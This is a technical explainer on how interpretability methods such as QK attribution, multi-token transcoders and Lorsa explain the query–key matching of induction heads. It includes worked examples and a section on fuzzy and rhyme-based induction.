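Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path instead of measuring it only at the end. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use them in a circuit-tracing method called ACC++. The path starts with all scores at zero, where the head attends equally to every position, and raises them together to their real values. If $c_{ij}$ is what candidate *i* adds to the score at position *j*, its credit for the attention weight on position *k* is

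$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 A_k(t)\,\Big(c_{ik} - \sum_j A_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big)\,dt$$

where $A(t)$ is the attention pattern at a fraction *t* of the path (and the scores already include the usual scaling constant).

In the five-token example, the gradient of the "Sally" logit peaks partway along the path, when "Sally" has half the attention. Its peak is 1.25 per unit of score, about four times its final value. Integrating over the whole path attributes the full rise in the attention weight, from 0.20 to 0.93, to the match. Multiplying this rise by 5 gives 3.66 logits, the same amount the logit falls when the match is removed.

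The bracket in the formula accounts for competition between positions by subtracting a candidate's attention-weighted average contribution over all positions. A candidate that adds 10 to every score therefore gets no credit, although it would come first in a plain list of score contributions.

The three approaches compare as follows on the idealized prompts:

| Credit for each match, in logits | One earlier "Aunt Sally" | Two earlier "Aunt Sally"s |
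|---|---|---|
| Local gradient times score | 1.27 | 0.26 |
| Removing that match alone | 3.66 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit | 3.66 | 1.43 |
| Cost of removing all matches together | 3.66 | 2.87 |

Only the integrated gradients add up to the joint effect in both cases, but they depend on where the path starts. Equal attention is a natural starting point for the toy circuit, but trained induction heads usually attend to the first token of the text when there is nothing to match.

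Franco and colleagues use the gradients to rank the candidates, then remove candidates from the top of the list and recompute the real attention weight until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation, and they repeat the process for the components that produced them.

Their candidates are not dictionary features. They split a head's QK matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes the score as a sum of separate channels:

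$$s_{qk} = \sum_r (x_q^\top u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r^\top x_k)$$

Each channel compares one direction at the query with one direction at the key. A candidate is what a single earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of these directions. The method therefore needs no trained dictionary and has no dictionary error. It tests the query and key sides separately.

The method produced much smaller graphs than its predecessor, which used a linear stand-in for softmax. For Gemma-2 2B, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the average graph shrank from 7,086 edges to 215. The main drawback is that many of the signals are hard to interpret. In an automated test, 63 percent of the channels' signals counted as interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 percent did in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models tested. The method also doesn't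 trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so in a large model where MLP features help build the key, part of the match would remain unexplained.

### Looking for a match that one already suspects

A researcher who suspects a particular match can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries together with keys that match them in one respect and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compare the average products of queries and keys:

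$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,\big]$$

Subtracting one group from the other cancels whatever they have in common. A singular value decomposition of the difference gives the directions in query space and key space that carry the match, and the number of large singular values is the number of dimensions the match takes up.

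In small attention heads trained on an artificial task, the method found the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both features it needed. With too little room, the head packed the features into overlapping directions, and the method got the count wrong.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one of their tasks, which resembles induction, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks which box holds a particular object, such as the jam. A head can find the answer by the object's identity or by its place in the list. In the Llama heads they studied, place in the list usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and identity took up 9 or 10.

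To test these subspaces, they swapped the relevant part of the key between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Like the attributions for "Aunt Mary Sue", this result suggests that one head can run an exact match alongside a less specific one.

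They can also split each attention score into a part from identity, a part from order and a remainder. The remainder measures how much the hypothesis leaves out, which a list of the largest feature pairs doesn't make obvious. (If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part goes to whichever one they subtract first.)

The method requires the researcher to define the match beforehand. The textbook account of induction makes this easy. The researcher compares keys whose preceding token is the current token with keys whose preceding token is something else. Someone who did this for the "Sally" prompt would probably find such a match if it existed, but would have had no reason to look for names of aunts and uncles, which QK attribution found without anyone specifying them beforehand.

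### The costs of working with pairs

The number of terms in an attention score grows with the number of active query features times the number of active key features. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, and every head has a score for every pair of positions.

Most pairs of query and key features seem not to matter. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an early attempt on GPT-2 Small, trained separate dictionaries for queries and keys with 2,400 features each, which allows about 69 million pairs across the 12 heads of a layer. A learned mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 of them and still reproduced the attention patterns accurately. Part of this reduction is unsurprising, because 80 to 95 percent of the features had stopped activating.

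The dictionaries in that experiment learned to reproduce attention patterns instead of queries and keys. Much of the variation in scores is among low scores, which softmax turns into weights near zero, so a dictionary that captures all of it wastes capacity. Similarly, a large term in a list of score contributions may explain nothing of interest if the position it belongs to receives almost no attention.

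Changing the model can also reduce how much there is to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90 percent of an average graph edge took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads.

Dictionary errors matter more in a product than in a sum. If the features captured 80 percent of what a match needs on both the query side and the key side, feature pairs would account for only 64 percent of the score. The other 36 percent would come from terms that involve an error on at least one side, which nobody can interpret.

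Rotary position embeddings complicate the formula itself. They rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the score becomes

$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{q-k} W_K\, x_k$$

and the same two features contribute differently at different distances. Franco and colleagues show that one can move the rotation into the vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$ and keep a single matrix for each head, provided the query and key weights have full rank, as they did in the models tested. This makes the matrix easier to analyze, but the contribution of a feature pair still varies with distance. For induction, this matters whenever the current token has occurred more than once and the head has to prefer one occurrence.

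Competition between positions remains the largest gap in QK attribution as Kamath and colleagues use it. They can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms that discourage attention, but a person has to find the important terms by inspection. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A higher scores. Someone who examined only the attention to B would see a good match, but no sign that the head would have attended to A if A had been present.

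Even a correct list of feature pairs describes only one prompt. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part of a year to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. On individual prompts, the attributions paired the feature for "1" with the feature for the remaining digits, and this pair seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

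## Replacing attention with sparse units

QK attribution explains the attention scores of a model's own heads, but a head isn't always a useful unit to explain. Luger and colleagues found that the head that attends from "776" to "1" in 1776 also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. Several heads may also perform one function together. Researchers have therefore tried to replace attention layers with a large set of sparse units that are each simple enough to describe, just as transcoders replace MLPs.

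Whether such units can explain the match path of induction depends mainly on where they get their attention patterns. A unit that reuses the model's patterns may show the copying of "Sally" more clearly, but like a frozen graph, it takes those patterns as given and so does not explain the search. A unit with its own queries and keys could in principle explain both the copying and the search.

### Autoencoders on the output of attention

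The simplest design is a sparse autoencoder on what an attention layer adds to the residual stream. It learns features that reconstruct this output, summed over the heads, one position at a time. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried it and several other designs in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), which they ask readers to treat like early results shared at a lab meeting. The autoencoder's features were broadly interpretable and included some for induction.

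Each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so what flows into a feature is a sum as well:

$$\sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A^h_{qk}\; e^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, x_k$$

where *e* is the direction that the feature reads. In the five-token prompt, a feature for saying "Sally" would get the same contributions as the "Sally" logit does in the frozen graph, so the autoencoder doesn't explain the match either.

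Jermyn and colleagues also added these features to attribution graphs as nodes. Unlike ordinary edges, the new nodes show the layer and position at which information moved. Adding them helped less than the researchers had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder describes both ends of the move. It takes in the residual stream at every position and predicts either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the following MLP. Each feature has an encoder that reads it at the source position, a fixed weight for every head in the layer, and a decoder that writes it at the destination. Its activation at position *q* is

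$$z^i_q = \sum_{k \le q} \Big( \lambda^i_0\, \delta_{qk} + \sum_h \lambda^i_h\, A^h_{qk} \Big) f_i(x_k)$$

Here $f_i(x_k)$ is the feature's activation at the source, $\lambda^i_h$ is its weight for head *h*, and $\delta_{qk}$ is 1 if the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. The $\delta$ term allows a feature to stay where it is, so the transcoder can also imitate an MLP. (Jermyn and colleagues call the weights a head loading vector. Unlike the head loadings of a graph edge, they are the same on every prompt.)

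The team trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to items that broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads the team already knew were induction heads. When the team grouped features by their weights for the heads, the induction features clustered strongly, and several often had nearly identical weights.

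The transcoder's training didn't identify which heads perform induction, so this is good evidence that it describes the copy path correctly. But it still takes the attention patterns $A^h$ from the model. Someone who reads many examples of one feature might notice that the word before the source is always the same as the word at the destination, and guess that attention depends on this match, but that would be the reader's own hypothesis about the examples. According to Jermyn and colleagues, none of their methods could explain how attention patterns form, even in principle, except one unfinished design that learned its own patterns.

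### Evidence for attention superposition

Jermyn and colleagues could also use the multi-token transcoder to test for attention superposition, the attention counterpart of superposition in MLPs. The hypothesis is that a model performs more distinct acts of attention than it has heads, so several heads share each act and each head takes part in several acts.

They trained a second version in which every feature could use only one head. To reach the same reconstruction error, it usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features as the ordinary version. The ordinary version was likely to have some advantage anyway, because the single-head version is a restricted form of it. The features themselves may be better evidence, because those restricted to one head more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

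Sharing may extend across layers too. Jermyn and colleagues picked the two layers with the clearest induction heads in the 18-layer model, layers 4 and 10, and trained sparse autoencoders on those heads' value vectors. At the same error, one autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. A design that treats each layer separately might therefore describe the same copying twice.

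### Training the model to attend less

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the source of the roughly 16-fold cut in query–key pairs behind each graph edge, puts a gate on every pair of positions:

$$g_{qk} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(s_{qk})\big), \qquad h_q = \sum_{k \le q} g_{qk}\, A_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

Each attention connection has a gate that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and a higher attention score makes 1 more likely. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss near a target. In GPT-2, 0.22 percent of the connections stayed open. The target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 0.44 percent stayed open.

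In the paper's induction test, GPT-2 receives a string of letters, then most of the same string again, and has to predict the next letter. Nine heads accounted for at least 90 percent of the sparse model's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 heads in the ordinary model. Each of the nine attended a fixed distance back, as induction heads do on this task. But when a whole string repeats, the right position is always the same distance back, so a head that used only distance would show the same attention pattern.

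Having fewer connections makes QK attribution more practical but doesn't replace it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query–key pairs in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence from the features for "large" to the output "small", compared with more than forty heads in the ordinary model. Explaining those five pairs still required tracing what produced their queries and keys. The keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries mostly on features for bracketed tokens.

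The explanation also applies only to the retrained model, which may solve a task differently from the original. And because the gates act after the softmax, a position with a closed gate passes on no content but still affects the attention weights of the other positions. In the five-token prompt, closing the gates for every position except "Sally" would leave the weight on "Sally" at 0.93, and fully explaining that weight would still involve the four closed positions.

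### An attention layer with its own queries and keys

The unfinished design that Jermyn and colleagues exempted is the attention replacement layer. It takes in the same residual stream as the original layer and has many more heads, with their own queries, keys, values and outputs. Training rewards it for reproducing the original output while keeping each head simple. A penalty for every head measures simplicity:

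$$\big( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it grows with the number of directions the matrix uses.

The range for $\beta$ matters for induction. Suppose $\beta = 0.75$ and every direction has a singular value of 1. A head that stores 100 unrelated skip-trigrams uses 100 directions in each circuit and has a penalty of $(100 \times 100)^{0.75} = 1{,}000$. Storing each skip-trigram in its own head would give a penalty of 1 per head, or 100 in total, so the penalty favors splitting them up.

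An induction head that can match any of 100 tokens and copy any of 100 tokens also has a penalty of 1,000. But splitting it by the token it copies produces 100 heads that each still need 100 query–key directions, for a total penalty of $100 \times 100^{0.75} \approx 3{,}162$. The penalty is therefore lower when induction stays in a single head.

The layer learned some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues blame the training setup, which had many adjustable parts and no clear measure of success. They think the approach can probably work but won't be easy.

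### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a similar design to work by simplifying the outputs, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their method, called Lorsa, takes in the residual stream at all positions and learns to predict what the attention layer adds. Every Lorsa unit has its own attention pattern $A^u$, but it reads only one direction of the residual stream as its value and writes only one direction as its output:

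$$z^u_q = \sum_{k \le q} A^u_{qk}\, (w_V^u \cdot x_k), \qquad \hat y_q = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^u_q\, w_O^u$$

Only the *K* units with the largest activations $z^u_q$ contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them are active at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 are active.

Ideally the queries and keys would be one-dimensional too, but the predictions got much worse whenever He and colleagues gave a unit fewer query–key dimensions than an original head, which has 64 in Pythia-160M. So they kept all 64 and saved parameters by having 64 units share each set of query and key weights. They point out that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only a few of its output directions are active at once.

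### The unit for "you"

One of the Pythia-160M units performs induction only for the word "you". After an earlier "thank you", for example, it would help to continue a second "thank" with "you". Its four parts compare with the textbook head as follows:

| Part | Textbook induction head | The "you" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The current token | The current token is one that often precedes "you", such as "with", "thank" or "do" |
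| Key | The preceding token | The preceding token is one of those words, and the current token is "you" |
| Value | The current token | The current token is "you" or "your" |
| Output | The same token | Several forms of "you" |

Unlike a frozen graph, this description includes the match. Its keys depend partly on "you" itself, whereas in the textbook account they depend only on the preceding token. Jermyn and colleagues had found signs of the same link with their transcoders, whose features were easier to interpret when training jointly determined what moves and where it moves.

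To find the features behind the queries and keys, He and colleagues removed one feature at a time and recorded the largest change in the attention pattern over a million tokens. This accounts for competition between positions, which a list of score contributions does not. But it produces separate lists for the query and key, without showing which entries go together. A unit might have the same two lists if it attended from any of these words to any "you" that followed any of them, so that "thank" could match "with". Such a unit wouldn't be doing induction, and feature pairs can rule it out, as they did for "Aunt Mary Sue".

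The unit draws almost equally on two original heads in layer 5. Both perform induction, though one contributes far more to induction overall (4.00 against 0.62 in He and colleagues' causal test). Across the whole model, about half the units come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more.

He et al. see such units as evidence of attention superposition. Luger et al., writing in May 2026, knew of no confirmed example of it in a real language model. As confirmation, they would want a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head and makes sense only when several heads are considered together. The "you" unit doesn't meet this standard, since each of its two heads is a recognizable induction head. The unit could be two similar heads doing the same work, as in the models Singh et al. trained.

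More recent work on weights suggests that attention heads share computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's parameters, instead of its activations, into components that can span several heads. Components in the attention layers usually did span several heads, and they jointly carried out behaviors such as attending to the previous token, which is the first step of induction.

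### Whose attention patterns does Lorsa explain?

Lorsa's training compares only outputs, so its attention patterns need not resemble the model's. If a unit finds the right position differently than the model does, analyzing its queries and keys explains only the replacement. On the "Sally" prompt, for example, a unit that attends from "Aunt" to any name would produce the right output. Training would penalize this unit on texts with several names, but only as often as those texts appear in the training data.

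He and colleagues compared three ways of setting the query and key weights:

| Query and key weights | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at first, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and fixed | 12.4% |

They conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original weights don't contain. Another explanation is that a layer with fixed weights can't have more distinct attention patterns than the model has heads, but a unit like the one for "you" needs a mixture of two.

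Lorsa explains nearly 99 percent as much variance with its attention weights fixed to the model's own as it does otherwise. The model's patterns are therefore almost good enough on average, and using them would remove the doubt about whether an explanation describes the model's matching or Lorsa's. But an average can hide rare behaviors, and the comparison doesn't measure induction separately.

Most Lorsa units never become active, which wastes much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, because attention outputs occupy only part of the available space and many units start outside it. The paper reports that starting each group of units from one original head, including its query and key weights, led to far fewer inactive units and better predictions.

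### Induction in a fully replaced model

The standard induction circuit needs two attention layers, so explaining one Lorsa unit covers only part of it. He et al. replaced both attention layers of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and its MLPs with transcoders. They then traced an induction example backwards through pairs of features. Ge et al. had done the same in GPT-2 Small, but with the model's own attention heads.

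Replacing every layer with sparse units is new, and it produced a clear graph of the induction circuit, including the step that matches the current token to its earlier occurrence.

The success is limited to a very small model that could do little else of interest. In the larger models, He and colleagues looked for pairs of Lorsa units that work together through Q- or K-composition, as the two heads of the induction circuit do. Their early attempts to find such pairs systematically failed, although they could follow the composition in one example.

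The same group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has since applied the approach to Qwen3-1.7B. Its Complete Replacement Models use Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLPs, with about 16,000 Lorsa units in each layer and 64 active at a time. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced that anyone can generate graphs from these models on Neuronpedia.

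In these graphs, Lorsa units are nodes alongside the transcoder features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting a unit shows the features that contributed most to its attention, both singly and in query–key pairs. The description of the "you" unit lacked such pairs. On the "Sally" prompt, a satisfactory graph would contain a unit that moves "Sally" to the end and whose strongest pairs link the current "Aunt" with a record of the earlier one. The announcement shows a graph for a different prompt and doesn't test whether the listed pairs determine where a unit attends.

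A chess model has provided a more detailed trial. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention and MLP layers of Leela Chess Zero in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They didn't freeze attention to compute the edges of their graphs. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the rest of the model run normally, and measured the relative change in later features:

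$$\mathrm{Eff}(f_i, f_j) = \frac{a_j^{\text{steered}} - a_j}{a_j}$$

This edge includes any effect the first feature has on where a later layer attends. In the five-token circuit, removing the record of "Aunt" at position 2 would lower the activation of a "Sally" unit from 4.66 to 1.00, giving an edge of about −0.79. With frozen attention, the edge would be 0. But removing most of the "Sally" content from position 2 could also produce an edge of −0.79, so we can't tell from the edge alone whether a feature took part in the match or the copy.

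### One rule or many units

Even a perfectly trained Lorsa might describe induction in the wrong units. Luger and colleagues object that in attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each unit writes along only one direction. An induction head can copy many different tokens, so these methods have to split it into many units, although it may be easier to understand as a single behavior. Luger and colleagues add that the query–key side remains high-rank, meaning it compares many directions at once.

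| Design | Source of attention patterns | Output of one unit | Could it show the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The model | One direction | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | The model, in a fixed mixture of heads | One direction | No, though examples may suggest it |
| Sparse post-training | The retrained model | Many directions | Only with QK attribution |
| Attention replacement layer | Learned | As many directions as needed | Yes |
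| Lorsa | Learned, shared within groups | One direction | Yes, for its own patterns |

The five-token circuit illustrates the objection. One head copies whichever of the four words has the right shifted token, but Lorsa would need a separate unit for each word, all with the same queries and keys. On the original prompt, the "Sally" unit would completely explain the output, including the match on "Aunt". If "Ruth" replaced "Sally", a different unit would become active. We couldn't predict this from the first explanation, because it wouldn't show that the model follows a general rule.

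Real Lorsa units don't divide induction quite so finely. The units that He and colleagues list for Pythia-160M include ones for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations, after "and" or "with", and in Italian. A Qwen3-1.7B unit that Neuronpedia labels as promoting "replace" also promotes "replacement", "substitution" and the Chinese word for "replace". Some of these divisions might be informative. If a model handles surnames differently from other words, one general induction unit would hide the difference.

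It may also be possible to regroup the units that belong to one mechanism. The multi-token transcoder's induction features had nearly the same weights for the heads, and Lorsa units that share queries and keys already form groups. But these groups are not a reliable guide, because He and colleagues found no clear connection between the units in some of them.

Jermyn and colleagues found a related problem when they clustered transcoder features. They expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but cluster sizes varied smoothly. This suggests that there is no natural point at which a collection of narrow copying units becomes one general rule.

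Lorsa's interpretability scores are inconclusive. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o described units from examples and then predicted, from the description alone, where each would be active. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features, Lorsa did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. In the chess model, three players rated how consistent each unit's examples were on a scale from 1 to 5. Lorsa units averaged 3.73, transcoder features 4.15 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05.

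These scores are strong evidence that splitting attention does not produce meaningless fragments. But a rule that Lorsa splits into a thousand clear units would score at least as well as one it keeps whole, because narrow units are easier to describe. The tests also covered only when units are active and which positions contribute, not which query and key features direct attention to those positions.

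The second half of the objection, about the query–key side, has more direct evidence. Lorsa failed with fewer query–key dimensions, and Jermyn and colleagues had trouble rebuilding attention patterns from one-dimensional comparisons, in which each query feature could interact with only one key feature. They couldn't reproduce the patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Induction suits this scheme unusually well, because "the current token is Aunt" needs to interact only with "the preceding token was Aunt".

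Matching of this kind may need many dimensions in any design, since a head that can match any token has to tell all the tokens apart. He and colleagues suggest this themselves, using induction as their example. Luger and colleagues think that most units of attention might need only two to six dimensions, but that some may need nearly as many as a whole head. For those larger units, a list of feature pairs can explain the match on one prompt, but researchers have little experience describing the whole comparison.

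## Matching on similar instead of identical tokens

Many induction heads in large models don't need an exact match. They treat an earlier passage as a match if it resembles the current one, for example because two words rhyme or mean the same thing in different languages. This is fuzzy induction, which Olsson and colleagues write as

$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \to [B]$$

where $A^*$ resembles *A* and $B^*$ resembles *B* in some internal representation. Literal induction is the special case in which both pairs are identical.

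The looseness can be in the match, in the output or in both, as in these invented examples:

| Match | Output | Earlier text | Current token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Identical | "Aunt Sally" | "Aunt" | "Sally" |
| Similar | Identical | "Aunt Sally" | "Auntie" | "Sally" |
| Identical | Similar | "Aunt Sally" | "Aunt" | "Sal" |
| Similar | Similar | "the temple" | "der" | "Tempel" |

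In a model without MLPs, a loose match would appear in the table $M_{match}$ as a large entry for two different tokens, such as "Auntie" and "Aunt". A loose output would appear as the same kind of entry in $M_{copy}$. In larger models, heads also compare features that earlier layers have built, so no table of tokens covers every match.

A graph built with frozen attention can show a loose output but not a loose match. A loose output passes through the values, so the graph can have an edge from a "temple" feature to "Tempel". A loose match affects only the attention scores. If "Auntie" replaced the last "Aunt", the graph would still have an edge from "Sally" to its logit, perhaps of a different size, but it would not show that the matched words were similar instead of identical.

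### Three heads from 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that fuzzy induction accounts for most in-context learning in large models. The fourth of their six arguments was that heads that pass the literal test on random tokens also do more abstract things. They described three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
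| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Word patterns | 8 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

(The paper's text puts the word-pattern head at layer 26 instead.)

The translation head matches and copies only approximately. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends from each word to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, so its attention jumps around where the word order differs. It doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further. The head's low copying score fits this, because the score measures how much a head promotes the attended token itself.

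Only the matching step is approximate in the word-pattern head. It was tested on lines like "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. To predict the number, the model has to find an earlier line of the same type. The head put about 65 percent of its attention in the right places, compared with about 25 percent if it had attended equally to all the earlier numbers. From "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "gray bird", so sharing a word was not enough. A frozen graph would presumably show a 0 copied from the "April fish" line, but not that both lines pair a month with an animal.

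Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and say the argument shows only that the claim is plausible. They could not prove mechanistically that induction heads work this way in general. They also left open why the same heads do both literal copying and more abstract matching. A head might run one general algorithm that reduces to copying when a text repeats, much as translating English into English amounts to copying. Or it might copy literally when it acts alone and match more abstractly when it uses the output of earlier layers.

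### A head that matches on vowel sounds

QK attribution later let researchers see what such a head compares. Luger and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers do fuzzier kinds of induction. One would expect this if the fuzzier heads need features that take several layers to build. The heads from 2022 don't follow this order, since the translation head comes well before the literal one, but three hand-picked heads from another model are weak evidence of a general trend.

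One of the fuzzy heads is active on poetry. In the text that Luger and colleagues examined, it does some ordinary induction, for example on a repeated "I'm". Its strongest attention, however, comes from "gleam", which has not occurred before. The tokenizer splits "gleam" in two, and both parts attend to the line break after "dream". The largest attributions compare with literal induction as follows:

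| Part | Literal induction head | Poetry head at "gleam" |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The current token is X | An "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | The token after X | A line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value | The current token is Y | The current token is a line break |
| Output | Say Y | Say a line break |

So the head predicts that the line will end after "gleam", because an earlier line ended after a word with the same vowel. It doesn't look for a rhyming word. Luger and colleagues see fuzzy induction as ordinary induction on features instead of tokens, and they attribute the fuzzy matching entirely to the QK circuit. Once the head attends to the earlier position, it copies the line break exactly as a head that matches identical tokens would.

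This account is based on the largest attributions for one example, and the feature labels don't show whether the match requires a full rhyme or only a shared vowel. An "ee" sound also occurs in "sleep" and "green", which don't rhyme with "gleam". Someone would have to substitute such words to find out.

Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Another kind of head matches the first item of one list with the first item of another, even if the items share nothing but their position. "Similar" can mean quite different relations, so a complete explanation has to specify which one a head uses.

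### The poetry head with attention frozen

The following description of a frozen graph for the "gleam" example is inferred from the four features above, not taken from a published result. The graph would have an edge from the "current token is a line break" feature after "dream" to the "say a line break" feature at "gleam". It would probably also have an edge from "dream" to the feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, since attention must have carried the sound to that position. But if later heads use the "ee" feature only in their keys, it would probably be missing from the pruned graph, like the record of "Aunt" at "Sally".

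The sound feature at "gleam" might still have a direct edge to the output, because a feature for the end of a line could itself promote a line break. A reader would then see a poem, a line ending and an earlier line break that the model copied, which is a believable explanation but omits the rhyme.

An idealized couplet shows where the graph would be wrong. Suppose "gleam" is the 30th token and there is one earlier line break. The head's attention score is 8 for that line break if the vowel before it matches the one in "gleam", 4 for the first token of the text, and 0 otherwise. The head adds 5 times its attention weight on the earlier line break to the logit for a new line break.

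| Change to the couplet | Line-break logit with frozen attention | Line-break logit in the full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| "stream" replaces "dream" | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| "river" replaces "dream" | 4.87 | 0.06 |

The second row shows a problem that literal induction doesn't have. In the "Aunt" example, replacing the first "Aunt" with any other word breaks the match, so one substitution with free attention reveals the missing step. Here, a researcher who tried "stream" would see no change and might conclude that the word before the line break is irrelevant. To test a fuzzy match, the researcher has to already suspect what the similarity is, then choose some replacements that keep it and others that remove it.

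The match mostly determines whether the head attends to a line break at all. Because the head copies the same token from every line break, attention self-repair would make the test even harder with longer poems.

### When the rhyme is in the output

To complete a rhyme, a model can match precisely but output a similar word instead of a copy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used attribution graphs to trace this in Qwen-3 models, on couplets such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" make the model attend to the end of the first line, where "end of a line" features are active. Attention then moves features for the sound "-ayed" to the current position, where they promote "laid".

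In this circuit, the model matches on position in the poem and copies the sound as part of the content. Frozen graphs could therefore show the sound features passing from one line to the next, but not why the model attended to the end of the first line. The paper supports that step with separate experiments. Suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those for another sound made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time.

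Some heads do almost no token matching. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) identified two heads in Gemma 2 9B that attend from every token of a couplet's second line to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They steered the model toward a different rhyme, recorded the two heads' activations, and inserted only those into a run without steering. On four couplets, this recovered 59 to 93 percent of the steering's effect on the logits. A frozen-attention explanation should lose little here, because the heads attend to the same two positions throughout the line and the content they read there varies with the rhyme.

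Both kinds of rhyme circuit need some record of how words sound, and models seem to have one before the first layer. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe to read the sounds of a word from its starting vector in Llama 3.2 1B. It was right for about 96 percent of single-token words, versus 42 percent with random vectors. Shifting a word's vector from one vowel toward another also changed which rhymes the model gave. A head could therefore compare sounds without much help from earlier layers, though the experiments don't test whether any head's queries and keys do so.

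A model may also record a sound at some position without using it there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. But when they replaced the residual stream at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched to that rhyme with any regularity. The others relied on the rhyme word itself. QK attribution is therefore better evidence than a probe for the poetry head, because it measures how much the sound at the line break adds to an attention score.

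### What the induction score misses

Researchers usually look for induction heads with a score that counts only exact token matches. Luger and colleagues measure it on ordinary text, as a head's average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The prefix-matching score measures the same thing on repeated random tokens. Neither counts attention from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", so the poetry head scores only on cases like "I'm", where the same token repeats.

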